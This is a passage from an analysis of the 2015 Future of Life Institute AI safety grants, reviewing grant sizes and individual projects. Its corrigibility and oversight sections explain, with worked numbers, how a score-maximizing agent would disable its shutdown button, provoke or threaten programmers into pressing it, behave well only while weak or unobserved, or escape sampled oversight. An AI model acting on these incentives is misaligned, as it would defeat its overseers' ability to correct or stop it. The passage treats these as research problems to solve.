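The median project grant was about $130,000, and the mean was about $149,000. FLI had planned for grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, but only Russell's $342,727 was above the middle of that range. Ten of the 32 project grants were below $100,000, three of them by less than $2,000. The center received $1.5 million, the most the call allowed and more than the 17 smallest project grants combined.

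Five of the 37 grants are within $2,000 of $100,000, and two are exactly $250,000. FLI had recommended those two sizes in its email to the finalists, so some teams probably wrote their budgets to fit. Another seven grants are exactly $200,000, a figure that was not in the email. Seven teams at six universities, working on subjects from robot explanations to financial markets, are unlikely to have arrived at the same cost independently. The panel had the power to adjust budgets, and it may have used $200,000 as a standard amount for established professors. The original requests would show whether it did, but FLI has not published them.

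The list doesn't show how long each project was to last, so comparing awards by size alone can mislead. Weller's project received $50,000 and asked for one year to survey the literature and build initial models. Its annual budget was therefore the same as that of a three-year project with $150,000.

The yearly amounts were also small. Open Philanthropy was surprised that many three-year projects cost less per year than a graduate student, and planned to find out why. These projects averaged about $60,000 a year, of which as little as $51,000 could be left for research after overhead. If all 32 project grants had lasted three years, the average before overhead would have been about $50,000 a year.

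FLI's plan had allowed for grants this small. At the bottom of the planned range, a three-year project would get about $33,000 a year. Nearly all the grants ended up in the lower half of the range, which was a change from the call.

### Many small grants or fewer large ones

If each project grant had been $300,000, the middle of the planned range, the same money would have paid for about 16 teams instead of 32. Whether that would have been better depends on how much a team gains from a larger grant.

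Suppose that the value of a project grows with the square root of its budget, so that a team needs four times the money to achieve twice as much. Dividing a fixed sum among twice as many equally good teams then raises the total value by 41%, and a funder should make its grants as small as it can. But projects also have costs that produce no results by themselves, such as hiring, paperwork and learning a new subject. If every project must spend a fixed amount F before it achieves anything, then a budget B divided among n teams yields

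n × √(B/n − F).

This is largest when each grant is twice the fixed cost, F. If the fixed cost is $65,000, the best grant size is $130,000, which was FLI's median. If the fixed cost is $150,000, the best size is $300,000, and FLI funded twice as many teams as it should have.

Nobody has measured these costs for the FLI projects, but they must have varied a great deal. They were low for someone like Grace, whose forecasting project was already running and who needed only part of a salary. For a professor who had to recruit someone, they were probably closer to the cost of a graduate student for several years. Some paperwork was also the same for every grant of a given kind. An institution outside the United States had to supply its charter and a list of its key staff and board members to show that it was equivalent to an American nonprofit. Cambridge had to do this for grants of $36,750 and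 $50,000.

A grant too small to pay for a new person can still cover a professor's summer salary, some travel or part of a current student's time. Because current students usually have a topic already, small grants may have encouraged professors to relabel existing research as safety work, which FLI had tried to exclude. A professor with a real interest in safety could also have used the money to turn a student toward it.

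The best argument for many small grants is that nobody knew which research would turn out to matter. GiveWell thought it was too early to have confident expectations about this, and hoped the competition would widen the range of approaches. Later judgments lend the argument some support. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer, judged four projects particularly likely to help the field grow. He thought another nine were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them, and unlikely to have happened without FLI's money. If the panel could not have told in advance which 13 these would be, funding half as many teams would have missed about half of them. However, Dewey had little confidence in these judgments because Open Philanthropy had not studied the projects in depth.

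Small initial grants also make sense if the funder can give more to the projects that go well. FLI had told finalists that it hoped to offer follow-up grants "in the near future". The one-year grants ended in August 2016, but FLI did not open its second competition until December 2017, and limited it to research on the safety of AI that matches or surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. A team that had finished a promising first year on a nearer-term problem would have had to look elsewhere for its next grant.

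## Technical awards: robustness, value learning, machine ethics and control

Twenty-two of the 37 awards, worth $3.6 million, paid for technical research on making AI systems behave as people want. The other three computer science awards went to Selman, Parkes and Wellman, whose projects were closer to forecasting or economics.

The Future of Life Institute published a summary or a technical abstract for every project but did not sort the projects by approach. The grouping in the table is one interpretation of those texts.

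| Group | Problem | Awards | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, verification, security and transparency | The system is unreliable, open to attack or hard to understand | 10 | $1,660,144 |
| Value learning | Nobody can write down everything that people want | 3 | $589,939 |
| Machine ethics | A decision has to respect moral considerations as well as wishes | 3 | $675,000 |
| Oversight, correction and self-modification | A system may have a reason to resist correction, or may change itself | 6 | $681,800 |

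A robot that brings medicine to a patient at home could face all four problems. It may misread an unfamiliar type of label, which is a failure of robustness. It may read the label correctly but not know whether the patient would rather sleep than wake up for the dose, a gap that value learning is meant to fill. If the patient secretly stops taking the pills, the robot needs some basis for deciding whether to tell the family, which is a matter for machine ethics. Control concerns what happens if its makers got any of this wrong. They must be able to stop the robot and change it, even when its current goal gives it a reason to carry on.

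### Systems that meet something new

Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University ($200,000) explained his project through the history of AI. Early programs worked in small, fully known worlds such as chess. From the 1980s, researchers used probabilities to handle "known unknowns", where the program has a list of possible answers but can't be sure which is right. For example, it may be unsure whether a patient with a cough has pneumonia. Dietterich wanted to work on "unknown unknowns", which the designers have not anticipated.

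Ordinary probabilities are little help with these, because a program can only divide them among the possibilities on its list. A camera system trained to tell dogs from cats will split 100% between the two whatever it sees, so a fox may come out as 95% dog. That number reflects how much more the fox looks like a dog than a cat, not whether it is either one.

Dietterich planned to combine two existing techniques. Anomaly detection scores how unusual an input is compared with the training data. Conformal prediction uses such scores to list acceptable answers. For each label, the program works out how odd the new image would be as an example of that label, and drops the label if the image is odder than, say, 95% of the known examples. A normal photo of a dog keeps one label, a blurred photo may keep both, and the fox may lose both. If no labels remain, the program should stop or ask a person.

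Standard conformal prediction guarantees that the correct label will be on the list 95% of the time, but only if new images come from the same source as the old ones. An image of a fox violates that condition. Dietterich hoped that better anomaly scores would keep the method safe even then.

For systems that act, Dietterich proposed a planner that would first rule out unsafe actions and only then look for the most beneficial one. A standard planner picks the action with the highest expected benefit, so a big enough gain can outweigh a small chance of disaster. Dietterich's planner would also monitor as many variables as possible, because a cleaning robot that measures only dirt can't detect that it is scratching the floor. However, monitoring more variables produces more false alarms. If a robot tracks 100 independent measurements and treats the most unusual 1% of values of each as a warning,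 it will have at least one warning 63% of the time when nothing is wrong. Stricter thresholds would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the real surprises.

Brian Ziebart of the University of Illinois at Chicago ($134,247) also addressed systems' overconfidence in unfamiliar situations. He proposed that a system facing a new situation assume the worst case that its past observations allow, then choose the answer that does best under that assumption. This is a minimax rule, meaning it minimizes the maximum expected loss.

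As an invented example, suppose a self-driving car that has learned mostly by day sees a shiny patch on the road at night. It can keep its speed or slow down. Let p be the probability that the patch is ice, P the range of values of p that the past data cannot rule out, and C the cost of an action. The car chooses the action a that achieves

min over a of { max over p in P of [ p × C(a, ice) + (1 − p) × C(a, dry) ] }.

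| Action | Cost if dry | Cost if ice | Expected cost if p = 10% | Worst expected cost if p is 10% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 100 | 10 | 60 |
| Slow down | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A standard system might carry over its daytime estimate of 10% and keep its speed, since the expected cost of doing so is 10 and the cost of slowing down is 20. The minimax car slows down, since its worst expected cost of keeping speed is 60. By day, when it has plenty of data, the range might be only 5% to 15%. The worst expected cost of keeping speed is then 15, so the minimax car keeps its speed.

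The same rule works when the system has to report a probability instead of choosing an action. If the scoring punishes confident mistakes heavily enough, the safest report is the probability in its range closest to 50%. That is 15% by day and 50% at night, when the report amounts to admitting ignorance.

If the designers set the range to allow every value from 0 to 100%, the car slows down for every patch, but if they make the range too narrow, the car becomes overconfident again. Ziebart planned to assume covariate shift, which means that the mix of situations can change, for example toward more night driving, but the link between what the car sees and what is there stays the same. A new road surface that looks like ice but isn't would break this assumption.

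Percy Liang of Stanford ($255,160) proposed a broader program with three parts. The first was a minimax method that trains a system to cope with any conditions within a "safe" family. The second would have the system learn the process behind the right answers instead of only reproducing them. In the third, the system would test its own assumptions while running and switch to a fallback when they failed. The third part overlaps with Dietterich's project and with the confidence estimates in Fuxin Li's project ($121,642), which was a borderline case for eligibility.

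Dietterich, Ziebart, Liang and Li together received $711,049 for work on how learning systems cope with unfamiliar inputs. Value learning, machine ethics and control each received less in total. Some duplication was likely, but their methods differed enough that one could succeed where another failed.

### Proofs, attacks and explanations

Three projects aimed for mathematical guarantees. Alex Aiken of Stanford ($100,813) had noticed that bugs in AI software can go undetected. If a faulty payroll program prints an absurd salary, somebody complains, but a faulty program for estimating probabilities may answer 30% when the correct figure is 25% without anyone noticing. Testing is a poor way to find such errors because nobody knows the correct figure beforehand.

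Aiken proposed to write the programs together with formal proofs that they obey the laws of probability. The plan covered several standard algorithms, each with its own meaning of "correct". For example, the junction tree algorithm must give the exact answer, while Gibbs sampling, which estimates probabilities from many random draws, only has to approach the right answer in the long run. The proof for each algorithm needs a different branch of mathematics, so the team also had to build a supporting library of formal results.

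Stefano Ermon, also at Stanford ($250,000), worked on algorithms meant to be fast and also produce a certificate of accuracy, such as a proof that the probability of a pedestrian stepping into the road lies between 2% and 4%. Exact methods become too slow for complicated problems, and fast approximate methods usually come with no guarantee of accuracy.

Both kinds of guarantee hold only if their assumptions do. A model of pedestrians that leaves out children chasing balls will still give the wrong number. Dietterich's unknown unknowns are mostly omissions of this kind, so the projects complement one another.

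André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon ($200,000) already had a tool, KeYmaera, for proving that moving machines such as cars and aircraft stay safe. Each proof covers both the computer's decisions and the physics of motion. Platzer had used it on ACAS X, a system that prevents collisions between aircraft, but this took considerable effort. That much effort is worthwhile for a system that aircraft use worldwide, but not for an ordinary robot. Platzer wanted to reduce the work required so that more designers would prove their machines safe.

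Benjamin Rubinstein of Melbourne ($98,532) planned software that attacks learning systems to find their weak points. An attacker can disguise an input, such as a spam message, or corrupt the data from which the system learns. Rubinstein treated both as optimization problems. The software would calculate how each small change affects the system's output, move in the most damaging direction, limit the change to what an attacker could do, and repeat. This can prove that a system is vulnerable, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is secure, because a better attack may exist.

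Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon ($200,000) wanted robots to answer questions about their own behavior. A person might ask a delivery robot why it arrived late, and the robot would answer using its logs of what it had sensed and done. Relying on those logs makes it harder for the robot to give a plausible explanation that has little to do with the real cause. According to the summary, people could then make corrections, which links the project to oversight.

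The last project in this group is Long Ouyang's ($99,750), on programs that infer a user's intentions from examples. It is another borderline case, since inferring intentions could as easily count as value learning.

### Inferring what people want from what they do

Value learning infers people's goals from their actions, often with a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. If a commuter regularly pays $5 for a 20-minute bus ride when a 50-minute ride costs $2, saving half an hour must be worth at least $3 to this person. A system could use that when it plans other trips.

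A commuter's choice of bus shows how much they value their time only if they chose well. Someone who takes the expensive bus because they have never heard of the cheaper one reveals nothing about the value of their time. Owain Evans of Oxford ($227,212) pointed out that existing algorithms assume people always make the best possible plans and carry them out. But people plan worse routes than Google Maps, misunderstand how their surroundings work, and give in to impulses.

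Procrastination shows how badly the assumption can mislead. Suppose Maya has to file a tax form by Wednesday. The job gets more unpleasant the longer she leaves it: it takes 6 units of effort on Monday, 8 on Tuesday and 11 on Wednesday. Missing the deadline would be as bad as 30 units of effort. Maya gives full weight to effort today but half weight to anything later. The table shows how bad each option seems to her, in the same units, on the day she considers it.

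| Day | File on Monday | File on Tuesday | File on Wednesday | What Maya does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 3 | 4 | 5.5 | Plans to file on Monday |
| Monday | 6 | 4 | 5.5 | Puts it off until Tuesday |
| Tuesday | | 8 | 5.5 | Puts it off until Wednesday |
| Wednesday | | | 11 | Files, since missing the deadline seems to cost 15 |

Maya spends 11 units of effort on a job that could have taken 6. An algorithm that assumes she chose optimally will infer that Wednesday was the best day for her, and therefore that filing on Monday would have been at least as bad for her as spending 11 units of effort. An assistant that acted on this inference would put off all her unpleasant tasks until the last moment, more reliably than she does herself.

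Evans wanted algorithms that consider another explanation, in which the true costs are 6, 8 and 11 and Maya undervalues the future. An assistant using that explanation would help her file on Monday.

The Wednesday filing fits both explanations, so the algorithm needs more evidence, such as Maya's plan on Sunday. If she also asks a friend to fine her for not filing by Monday night, she is very unlikely to have a real preference for Wednesday, because someone who did would have no reason to set up the fine.

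But the algorithm can draw this conclusion only if its designers have already given it a model of procrastination. If Maya had instead misread the deadline, the algorithm would need a different model of error. The more kinds of error the algorithm allows for, the more sets of preferences fit the same behavior, until almost any action is compatible with almost any preferences.

Evans planned to compare the algorithms' conclusions with people's own judgments of their preferences. The test is sensible but not fully independent, since people can be wrong about what they prefer. The project would also examine whether a machine could learn all human values this way, which is much harder than learning a single preference, such as when someone wants to file a form.

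Stuart Russell's project at Berkeley ($342,727) addressed the same difficulty by considering the limits of human ability. Russell's summary points out that people haven't cured cancer because they can't, not because they don't care. A machine that can reason better than people therefore has to work out what a person of limited ability would do with a given set of goals, and compare that with what the person does. Russell also considered the machine's own limits. A car that takes ten seconds to work out the ideal response to a child in the road has reasoned badly, so the machine must also decide when to stop reasoning.

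Russell planned to treat value learning as a cooperative game between a person and a machine. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if unobserved, but in a cooperative game the person can teach. For example, a cook who knows that a robot is learning may work slowly and exaggerate the important movements, and the robot should treat this as a lesson, not as evidence that the cook likes being slow. The robot also doesn't have to copy the cook's movements, because it has different abilities and may find a better way to the same result.

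The project also aimed to determine how the harm from a wrong goal depends on the machine's ability. A weak system with a slightly wrong goal does little damage, but a more capable one does more because it finds more effective ways to pursue that goal. If Russell could state this relationship mathematically, the result would give some idea of how accurate value learning has to be before a more capable machine is safe to use.

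Kaj Sotala's project ($20,000) addressed an assumption behind the other two, that the machine describes the world in roughly the terms people use. A system that observes someone keeping an inconvenient promise cannot make sense of the behavior if it has no concept of a promise. Sotala planned to review the research on how people form concepts and to test whether deep learning could acquire what he called moral concepts, the concepts in which people express their values.

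### Moral rules and moral judgments

Value learning is a way to find out what particular people want, but those people may want something wrong. The machine ethics projects were about moral considerations that should affect a decision whatever the user prefers. Designers can build these considerations in as constraints, or the system can learn them as preferences.

A constraint removes options before the system compares them, whereas other considerations can outweigh a preference. Suppose a delivery robot can take a 10-minute route through a private garden or a 14-minute route by road. If it has learned from people's choices that avoiding a trespass is worth 3 minutes, it counts the garden route as 13 minutes and takes it. If its designers have forbidden trespassing, it takes the road. The constraint makes the robot more predictable, but learned weights handle unforeseen cases better. For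 example, a robot carrying a defibrillator to somebody whose heart has stopped ought to cross the garden, and designers who forbade trespassing may not have thought of that case.

Francesca Rossi of Padova ($275,000) relied mainly on constraints in her project on groups in which people and machines decide together, such as doctors and a diagnostic system. Groups usually combine opinions by some form of voting, but a majority can vote for something unsafe. Rossi wanted a procedure that checks the options against safety constraints and ethical principles as well as the members' preferences. Some constraints would have priority over others or apply only in certain contexts, and a separate component would resolve conflicts between them. In the defibrillator case, saving a life would outrank the ban on trespassing.

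Rossi's abstract also covers uncertainty. A car that must never risk injuring anyone can't be driven at all, so a workable rule limits the probability of a violation instead. But even if the limit looks strict for one decision, the risks add up over many. If the rule allows a one-in-a-million chance of injury per trip, ten million trips will cause up to ten injuries on average. Logic alone can't determine whether that is acceptable, so somebody has to decide.

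Vincent Conitzer of Duke University received $200,000 for a project that gave more weight to learning. According to Conitzer's summary, most AI systems judge actions only by their consequences, while people also care about rights, family roles, past promises and motives. The team planned to collect such factors from moral philosophy and surveys, then use machine learning to find which ones affect people's judgments. Where the factors conflict, the team would use game theory and social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's views into one decision.

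People's moral judgments are often biased, as Conitzer acknowledged, so a system that learns from them may learn the biases too. He hoped that people would compare their judgments with the system's and notice where they had been partial or had overlooked something. But when the two disagree, someone still has to decide which is right. Evans had the same difficulty in separating Maya's preferences from her mistakes, although Maya could be asked about them, and no one has comparable authority on morality.

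Daniel Weld of the University of Washington ($200,000) worked on planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. If the goal is only to fetch coffee quickly, nothing in it rules out a plan that knocks over a vase on the way. Weld wanted to let people specify social norms that an agent "will not knowingly violate". A robot that broke the vase without foreseeing it would still meet this standard. Weld's abstract also lists the problem of connecting a word like "harm" with things the planner's sensors can detect.

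### An agent with no reason to resist correction

The six projects in the last group start from the possibility that a system's goal is wrong despite all this work, in which case its makers have to be able to correct it. Benja Fallenstein's project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received $250,000 and included research on "corrigible" agents, which don't resist being switched off or changed.

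The starting point was *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, January 2015), which models an agent that acts to maximize its expected score. The agent takes an action, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent then acts again. A corrigible agent should shut down if someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the press, make sure any machines it builds also obey the button, and otherwise do its job.

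An example with invented numbers shows why this is difficult. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for normal work and 2 for an obedient shutdown, and there is a 40% chance that the programmers will press the button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 points. If disabling the button uses up 1 point, the agent gets 9 by doing so, and it therefore disables the button. If the programmers raise the reward for shutdown to 15, the agent does best by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving badly on purpose. The shutdown reward has to be 10, the same as the reward for normal work, for the agent to gain nothing from interfering.

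A method called utility indifference keeps the two equal automatically. Its inventor, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, was another of the paper's co-authors. Whenever the programmers press the button, the agent receives its shutdown score plus a correction:

correction = (expected score from normal work if nobody presses the button) − (expected shutdown score if somebody does).

In the example, the correction is 10 − 2 = 8. Shutdown then brings 2 + 8 = 10 points, the same as normal work, so the agent would only lose a point by disabling the button.

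Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in the method. One is that the agent has no reason to keep its shutdown system working, because the correction makes up for any loss. If it were writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, for example, it would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button.

The other fault is that the agent can gain by having its button pressed whenever it has bad luck. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, and the agent can build a mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands on tails. Without the arm, its expected score is 5. With the arm, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected score if the button isn't pressed is 10. The correction then gives the agent 10 points on tails as well, so it builds the arm, even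 though the arm has no effect on the coin. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might threaten to do damage whenever it had bad luck, so that its programmers would press the button for it.

Soares and colleagues rejected a simpler remedy, penalizing deception and resistance directly, because the agent would still gain from resisting and would search for a form of resistance that the penalty didn't cover. They wanted an agent that had no incentive to resist, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to build one.

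Fallenstein's grant funded work to improve these models and to study related problems, such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. In the summary, Fallenstein compared the work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903, long before anyone could build a space rocket. The comparison is a little generous, because Tsiolkovsky already knew the physics that real rockets would obey, while nobody in 2015 knew whether advanced AI would maximize an explicit score. Soares and colleagues expected the eventual theory to look nothing like their model. But if Bostrom is right, the incentive to avoid shutdown doesn't depend on such details.

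### Consulting a person once in 100,000 decisions

Paul Christiano of Berkeley ($50,000) proposed a way to supervise a system that makes too many decisions for people to check. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), the award page, describes the method as a middle course between involving a person in every decision and letting the system pursue a goal unsupervised.

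Christiano had explained the method in a blog post that survives on Arbital as *Human in counterfactual loop*. Before each decision, the system in effect flips a coin that comes up heads 0.001% of the time. If it comes up heads, a person reviews the decision, if necessary long afterward, and gives a verdict; otherwise nobody is consulted. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on its prediction.

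A system that makes a million decisions a day would need about ten reviews a day. One or two people could spend an hour on each, far longer than if they had to approve every decision as it came up. Because a coin determines which decisions a person reviews, the system can't tell beforehand which ones they will be, so it can't predict well on only those.

The method can fail if the system predicts the person's verdict wrongly, or if the decision is too complicated for the person to judge. Rare disasters are a particular worry because reviews alone would never teach the system to avoid them. If one decision in a million is catastrophic, the system above will make one every day, but the coin will select one for review only about once in 270 years. Christiano expected a capable system to draw on other evidence as well. After hearing someone say "please be careful with those boxes", it shouldn't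 need an example of a dropped box to predict that the person would object.

Arbital's page also acknowledges that any oversight depends on the system's cooperation, and that a system that tried to exclude people would have many opportunities. Christiano answered that oversight that takes little human effort can extend to more kinds of action, including attempts to escape oversight. This helps as long as the system acts on the verdicts it predicts, which again raises some of the difficulties Fallenstein was studying.

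Open Philanthropy counted Christiano's project as value learning, together with Russell's and Evans's, which is reasonable because all three systems learn from people. FLI's announcement mentioned three unnamed projects on learning human preferences from behavior, and Christiano's may have been the third. But Christiano's system predicts a person's verdict on a particular decision, and doesn't have to work out what anybody ultimately wants. Asked on Monday whether to file the tax form now, Maya would say "tomorrow", and a system that predicted her immediate answer would wait. Evans's system would try to infer her real preference instead. Christiano's best defense is that the overseer has time to think, so the system should predict what Maya would say after careful reflection, which might well be "now".

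### Machines that rewrite themselves

A system is harder to correct if it can change its own program or design its successor. Ramana Kumar of Cambridge ($36,750) and Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA ($196,650) proposed almost opposite ways to keep such a system safe.

Kumar worked with agents that take an action only after proving that it is safe. Suppose such an agent wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It can't predict everything the successor will do, because if it could, it wouldn't need a smarter one. It therefore has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Fallenstein and Nate Soares on this problem of how an agent can reason reliably about improved versions of itself.

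Mathematical logic makes such trust hard to justify. The agent can prove that its successor will do only what the successor has proved to be safe. But to conclude that those actions are safe, the agent must also assume that whatever the successor can prove is true. If both use the same proof system, the agent must make this assumption about its own system.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose a system of that strength could prove, for every statement P, that if it can prove P, then P is true. If P is "0 = 1", the system could prove that if it can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since it can also prove that 0 is not 1, it could prove that it will never prove 0 = 1, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, and an inconsistent system can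 prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe.

Löb's theorem extends the result to every single statement. Writing □P for "the system can prove P", it holds that

if the system proves (□P → P), then it proves P.

The system can prove that its own proof of a statement would be correct only if it can already prove that statement. The agent would therefore have to check the safety of each of its successor's actions itself, which would make the successor of little use.

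*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains that a mathematical system can prove the soundness only of systems weaker than itself. An agent can work within this limit by building a successor with a weaker proof system, but each generation would then be able to prove less than the one before, and eventually too little. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) considered letting the successor prove theorems but not act, or limiting which parts of its program a machine may rewrite. Both options are safer but give up much of the benefit of self-improvement.

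By 2015 researchers had found several partial solutions on paper. Kumar planned to turn some of them into working toy agents, using software that checks every step of a proof. The existing software had poor support for reasoning about itself, so part of the aim was to find out what was missing. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes the kind of tool involved. It uses the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" in the proof checker HOL4 and justifies it by assuming that an extremely large infinite set exists, so the trust has to come from an assumption outside the original system.

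Steunebrink thought proofs were the wrong tool, and his abstract makes three objections to them. Proofs depend on idealized assumptions that only roughly describe the real world and the desired constraints. Because of Löb's theorem, a system that relies on proofs loses trust in its future versions. Finally, a machine would need either enormous foresight or an impossibly long search to find a useful change that is also provably good.

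Steunebrink proposed what he called experience-based AI. Such a system makes many very small changes to itself without first proving anything about them. Each change is tentative and reversible. The system phases it in gradually if experience supports it and drops it otherwise. The researchers would put the growing system under pressure to test whether it still kept to its constraints when those constraints got in its way.

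This is closer to how engineers normally improve things, and it avoids Löb's theorem because the system doesn't have to prove its own reliability. But testing gives weaker assurance. If a system keeps to its constraints in 1,000 independent trials, one can be 95% confident only that it breaks them less than about 0.3% of the time under similar conditions. Reversing a change to the program also leaves any damage it did in place. Testing may also miss the problem Bostrom warned about, that a capable machine might behave well for as long as it is weak.

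Kumar's approach does not resolve Steunebrink's first objection, about idealized assumptions. But a proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including cases that no tester would think of. The two methods could be combined, using experience to test the assumptions and proofs to establish what follows from them. The proof-based approach still has supporters. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in verification and in language models has made it worthwhile to require that a program's changes to itself come with proofs.

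Seth Herd of Colorado ($98,400) studied a less deliberate kind of change. His team had a simplified model of how the brain directs behavior, and expected others to build AI along similar lines because so much neuroscience is available to copy. They planned to observe how the model changed as it learned. Its motives might drift, as when a goal of helping people turns into a goal of winning their praise. Its concepts might also drift while its motives stayed the same. If a system's concept of a person narrowed, for example, a rule against harming people would protect fewer of them. Fallenstein's project included a version of this second problem, which was how to identify the things a goal refers to within a machine's representation of the world.

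Adrian Weller of Cambridge ($50,000) looked at whether some AI agents could police others. They might report unusual behavior, or set traps for agents that misbehave when they appear to be unobserved. Weller left open whether the policing agents should also be allowed to intervene. Limiting them to reporting would keep people in charge, though people may respond too slowly, while letting them intervene would require someone to check that their own goals are reliable.

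## Awards in economics, law, ethics, autonomous weapons, policy and education

The other 15 awards, worth $3.1 million, dealt with the people and institutions around AI, such as tax systems, markets, courts, armies and universities. Nearly half of the money went to one policy center at Oxford and Cambridge. According to the Future of Life Institute's published project summaries, most of the teams planned to build models, analyze concepts or hold meetings. Only Heather Roff, Katja Grace and Owen Cotton-Barratt said they would collect data.

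### Taxes when machines do the work

Michael Webb of Stanford ($76,318) started from the possibility that automation could lead to higher taxes, which would slow technological progress. As machines replace workers, the government needs more tax revenue to support people without jobs. But technological progress depends on human effort, and people tend to make less effort when taxes take more of the reward.

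Suppose a country has 100 people, and each person without work needs 36 units of income a year. An untaxed worker produces 100 units, and output falls by one unit for each percentage point of tax.

| People without work | Tax needed from each worker | Tax rate | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 10% | 90 |
| 40 | 24 | 40% | 60 |
| 50 | 36 | No rate is high enough | |

With 50 people out of work, each worker has to support one other person. No tax can raise the 36 units this takes, because revenue peaks at 25 units per worker, at a 50% rate. Above that rate, workers cut back so much that revenue falls.

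Automation also makes the remaining workers more productive. If it doubles what each of them can produce at any tax rate, a tax of about 24% is enough to support the 50. But if the government charges 40% until then, engineers and researchers also work less, which delays the doubling. The government might do better to borrow for some years, or to subsidize research while taxing other work. Webb wanted to find the best path of taxes and subsidies over the whole transition. He thought some paths could leave people far better off after a few decades, and might avoid the conflict altogether.

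How serious the conflict is depends on who earns the income. In a highly automated economy, much of it could go to the owners of machines and land. Taxing land doesn't make anyone work less, though taxing the profits from machines may discourage people from building them. Webb's project belonged to the "beneficial" half of FLI's test. It had little to do with how machines behave, since AI systems that did exactly what their owners wanted could still leave most people without an income.

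### Many AIs with different owners

Computer scientists David Parkes of Harvard and Michael Wellman of Michigan received $200,000 each to study systems of many AIs. Such systems can go wrong even if every AI does what its owner wants.

Parkes planned to use mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested participants will produce a desired result. One of the two problems in the abstract was how to run experiments when several parties could learn from them. Computer scientists call the basic version a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler who has to find out which of several slot machines pays best.

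Suppose ten hospitals each have an AI that chooses treatments for 100 patients. The old treatment cures 60 of them. A new one is equally likely to cure 80 or 30, so it cures 55 on average, and a hospital that tries it loses an average of five cures. The other nine can then copy the new treatment if it works and ignore it if it doesn't, which gains them ten cures each on average, or 90 in total. But if each AI's goal is to cure its own hospital's patients, they will all wait for another hospital to go first. A good mechanism would reward the hospital that runs the test.

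The hospitals might also refuse to share results that could identify their patients, so Parkes wanted algorithms that protect privacy. The other problem in the abstract was how to coordinate AIs that plan or learn by trial and error in changing surroundings. The theory is harder to apply here because agents that are still learning don't always respond to incentives as perfectly rational ones would. It also assumes that somebody enforces the rules and that the AIs cannot evade them.

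Wellman chose to study financial markets, where AIs already interacted on a large scale. Programs dominated the trading of many assets and acted much faster than people can react. Wellman wanted to know how these programs could destabilize markets, and how the damage could spread to the rest of the economy.

A small network of debts shows how it might spread. A fund owns shares worth 100 and owes 90 to Bank B. Bank B also has 20 in cash and owes 105 to Bank C, so everyone can pay. Then trading programs push the shares down by 20%, and the fund has to sell at the low price. It can pay Bank B only 80. That leaves Bank B with 100, so Bank C loses 5, although neither bank owned any shares. The losses remain even if the price recovers an hour later.

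Wellman planned to study such chains together with simulated markets of trading programs. He would use game theory to identify which strategies traders would choose in response to one another. This matters because a dangerous strategy will spread if it is profitable, but traders will probably drop it if it loses money. He aimed to design market rules and monitoring tools that would keep trading stable. Financial regulators had their own reasons to pay for this research, so the case that it needed FLI's money is weaker than for most of the 15.

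### Liability and a code of ethics

Peter Asaro of The New School, a New York university, received $116,974 to study who should be liable when an autonomous system breaks the law or causes harm. According to Asaro's abstract, existing law has trouble with such cases because the people who make and use the system may be unable to predict what it will do, and because the system is not a legal person that a court can hold responsible.

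Suppose someone asks an AI shopping assistant to find the cheapest source of a medicine, and it orders a dangerous fake from an unlicensed seller. Neither the user nor any programmer told it to buy a fake. Courts usually find negligence only if a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm, so the victim may have nobody to sue except a seller who has disappeared.

One answer is strict liability, under which the maker pays for harm whether or not it was at fault, and so has a reason to take care. If its assistants cause $10 million of harm a year and a $2 million safety check would halve that, the maker saves $3 million by paying for the check, whereas without liability it would save $2 million by skipping it. But strict liability may keep useful products off the market, and Asaro wanted rules that would not stifle innovation.

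Asaro planned to separate the causal, legal and moral meanings of "agent", which people conflate in ordinary language. The assistant is an agent in the causal sense because it caused the purchase, but that does not settle whether it could ever be a legal or moral agent. The project would then survey current law, consider possible regulations and present its recommendations in a book. Clearer liability would probably help most with frequent, moderate harms, but it gives little protection against a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

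Michael Wooldridge of Oxford received $125,000 to lay the groundwork for a code of ethics for AI researchers. The model was medicine, where researchers are expected to consider ethical problems while still planning a study. Wooldridge and two colleagues, whose expertise covered AI, philosophy and applied ethics, planned to apply its lessons to medical AI, self-driving vehicles and automated trading.

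Medicine is an imperfect model. A doctor who tests a drug knows who the patients are and can ask for their consent, but a researcher who improves a general learning algorithm may harm nobody in the laboratory, and other people decide later how to use it. A code for AI would have to specify how far ahead researchers must look. The team also planned to ask whether a code could reduce the risks of future research into superintelligence, where it might be too late to write the rules after the first accident.

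### What makes human control of a weapon meaningful

Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918, about 2% of the total awarded, for the only project devoted to weapons. Diplomats had begun to discuss autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person selecting each one. Many of them agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" but had not agreed on what the phrase meant.

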